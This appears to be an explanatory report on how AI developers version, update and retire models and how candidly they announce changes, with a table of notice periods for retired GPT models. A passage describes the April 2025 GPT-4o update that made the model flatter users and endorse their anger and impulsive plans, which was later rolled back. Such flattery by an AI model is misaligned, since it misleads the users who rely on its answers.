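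Both developers now use model names without dates, which makes a fixed version harder to recognize. Anthropic states that its undated names from the 4.6 generation onward each refer to a single snapshot. In a list compiled by a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*, GPT-5.5 has a dated version but the GPT-5.6 models do not. OpenAI does not specify in its retirement rules whether an undated name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" always refers to the same weights.

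Google makes a looser promise that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it recommends them for most finished apps. It gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model. Names containing "latest" switch to each new release, and Google emails a warning two weeks before the switch.

### Google's redirect of a dated name

A dated model name can be reassigned to a different version. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the March preview's name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it. Google announced the redirect with the release and told developers they did not need to do anything to get the improved model.

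Google disclosed the redirect at the time, so it was not a silent change. But developers who had chosen the dated name to avoid surprises got a new model, and they could not return to the March version by requesting it. A researcher who used the same name in April and June would have been comparing two models while believing they were the same.

An older Google documentation page warned that the company could swap an experimental model for another "without prior notice". But the March model was a preview with a date in its name, and developers had good reason to read the date as a version. Google's current two-week notice rule for previews might not prevent a repeat, because it covers retiring a model, and Google could argue that a name redirected to another model still works.

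### The same snapshot with different answers

Even a developer that never points a dated name at a different model guarantees only that the weights, and perhaps some of the configuration, stay the same. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms" and did not change. But the serving faults of that August and September affected customers who had requested a fixed version of Sonnet 4, at very different rates depending on which company's cloud they used.

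OpenAI's repairs to image processing could also change a model's answers while its name stayed the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the API on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can use. The fault had made both models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Image tests from the first three days may have measured the fault as well as the models. OpenAI had repaired a smaller image fault in GPT-5.4 in March. It did not specify whether either repair had altered any weights.

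In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and added, "Model and model weights are unchanged." That statement rules out a switch to a cheaper model, but not a fault in the faster serving system like the one a speed optimization caused at Anthropic in 2025.

Customers who want consistent results also have to keep track of which settings they can use. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so a program that still sends a temperature gets an error if it moves to that version. Claude models from 4.7 onward reject any temperature but the default, even in older versions of the API. Outsiders therefore can't use border inputs to check those models, because the method needs a temperature of zero.

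### Why chat users can't fix a version

Coding assistants give users some control over which model version they use. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, short names such as "opus" move to newer versions over time, but a full model name fixes the version. At one point, "opus" selected Opus 4.7 for customers using Anthropic's own platform on Amazon's cloud, but Opus 4.6 for those using Bedrock, Amazon's model service.

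In a chat app, one name can refer to several models at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7, 2026, introduce "GPT-6" in the Chat tab. Under that name, Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol, while the Free and Go plans got the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Someone whose Plus subscription lapsed could find GPT-6 noticeably worse the next day even though OpenAI hadn't changed anything.

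ChatGPT subscribers can sometimes choose an older model, but only until OpenAI removes it, and OpenAI may update it in the meantime. In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI acknowledges that even subtle changes may disrupt people's work. It points them to ChatGPT's personality settings but offers no minimum notice period and no way to keep a particular version.

### The promise to announce subtle updates

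On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In that day's release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it said made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but did not mention flattery.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A ChatGPT user who talked to GPT-4o throughout that week therefore used the new weights, then the new weights with a different prompt, and then the old weights, all under the same name.

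OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain each update's known limitations.

OpenAI has kept the first promise much of the time. Ten days later it recorded a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that was meant only to make the model call its image tool when needed. In January 2026 it announced a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant. In March it said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe", a claim specific enough for users to check.

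OpenAI also had lapses. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. Its model release notes have no entry for the deployment, so anyone relying on them learned of the update only when OpenAI undid it. That September, users discovered the safety router before OpenAI confirmed the test.

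A longer delay followed in January 2026. On January 10 OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, the Extended time too. The first mention of either change in the release notes came 25 days later, on February 4, when OpenAI restored Extended. OpenAI lowered Standard and Light deliberately, so it could have announced those changes in advance, though not the accidental one. It might argue that thinking time is a setting and not an update to "the models", but that distinction would have mattered little to a subscriber who selected Extended to get more careful answers.

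OpenAI has mostly not kept the second promise. It did list limitations for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode, warning of small drops in audio quality and unexpected changes in pitch. But its notes on later updates to its Instant models describe almost nothing but improvements. The May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant mentions the loss of the canvas feature for editing documents but lists no weakness in the answers.

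### The two removals of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison notes that the old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and that existing GPT-4o chats would open in the new model. After protests, Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

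OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. "Plenty" of notice has no exact meaning, but the 15 days can be compared with OpenAI's notice periods for other models. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports the three-month notice for GPT-5. Releasebot, a site that copies the company's announcements, includes the notice for GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

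| Model | Announced | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 2025 | As each account got GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4o, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 23, 2026 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

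Of these models, only GPT-4o had users who had been publicly promised plenty of notice. Yet even the second time OpenAI retired it, they got 15 days, half as long as users of GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced the retirement, but by its own standards 15 days was not plenty. Some business customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3, according to OpenAI, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job.

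OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom complained that GPT-5.2 had more guardrails and lacked GPT-4o's warmth. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because only paying subscribers could select older models. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

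In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote, "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when." By then, GPT-5.2's thinking times had been lower for 19 days, and OpenAI would not mention this in its release notes for another six days.

GPT-4o remained in the API, but people who missed the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT may have had no fixed version of it to go back to. The snapshots due to retire from the API in January 2027 date from August and November 2024, and ChatGPT's users received several updates after that. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated API model within weeks, but the list of upcoming retirements includes no 2025 version of GPT-4o.

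### What a useful notice would contain

OpenAI once argued that it could not describe some changes properly. In August 2024 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and announced the change with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements". It said users tended to prefer the new version, but that working out how to measure and communicate changes in behavior was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

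Fine-tuning can change many behaviors at once, including some that nobody thought to test, so a developer can't always describe an update completely. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery in its release process for the April 2025 update, so it had no score to publish. But a developer can still write a useful notice. It can report changes in the average length of answers, the rate of refusals and the scores on its existing tests. It can also describe changes to prompts and settings exactly, because its staff wrote them. A lack of research methods can't explain why OpenAI's entire note on GPT-4o mini in November 2024 was that it had updated the model for certain users.

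A customer trying to work out why answers have changed needs to know when the change took effect, which products and plans it covers, and whether it was made to the weights, the prompt, a setting or the serving system. OpenAI's October 29, 2026, note on GPT-6 provides some of this information clearly. It says that answers will be more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users, and that for Plus and Pro subscribers the change affects only the model that takes over when they reach their message limits.

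The notice should also report known losses. Anthropic's March 2026 changelog entry on Claude Code gave the new effort level but left out the slight drop in intelligence that its tests had found. For the app that cut the accountant's contract, the developer of Heron 3 could have written:

"From 10 p.m. on Monday, the Heron 3 app will read only the first 30 pages of a document. Replies to long documents will arrive sooner, but the app will miss anything on later pages. The change does not affect the API. You can turn off the limit in the settings."

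With that notice, she would have known on Tuesday why the app could not find a clause on page 52.

Such a notice takes a few minutes to write, but measuring the losses, at MarginLab's prices, would cost thousands of dollars for each version tested to detect a three-point drop. That is little for a company with millions of customers. Keeping the old version available is probably the most expensive part, because its weights take up space on a group of chips even if few people use it. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A developer that cannot afford to keep the old version for long could still keep both versions available for a few weeks.

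Developers have legitimate reasons to delay or limit some notices. They can't announce an accidental fault before they find it, and an urgent safety repair should not wait two weeks. Developers also try new versions on a small share of users, who might judge the answers differently if they knew about the test. A developer could still tell those users afterward, which would at least explain any odd behavior they had noticed.

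Candid release notes can also embarrass a developer. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because test results and feedback from trial users were positive. Including the testers' doubts in the release notes would have invited criticism on the first day, but it would also have given users a reason to be wary when the model started praising their bad ideas.
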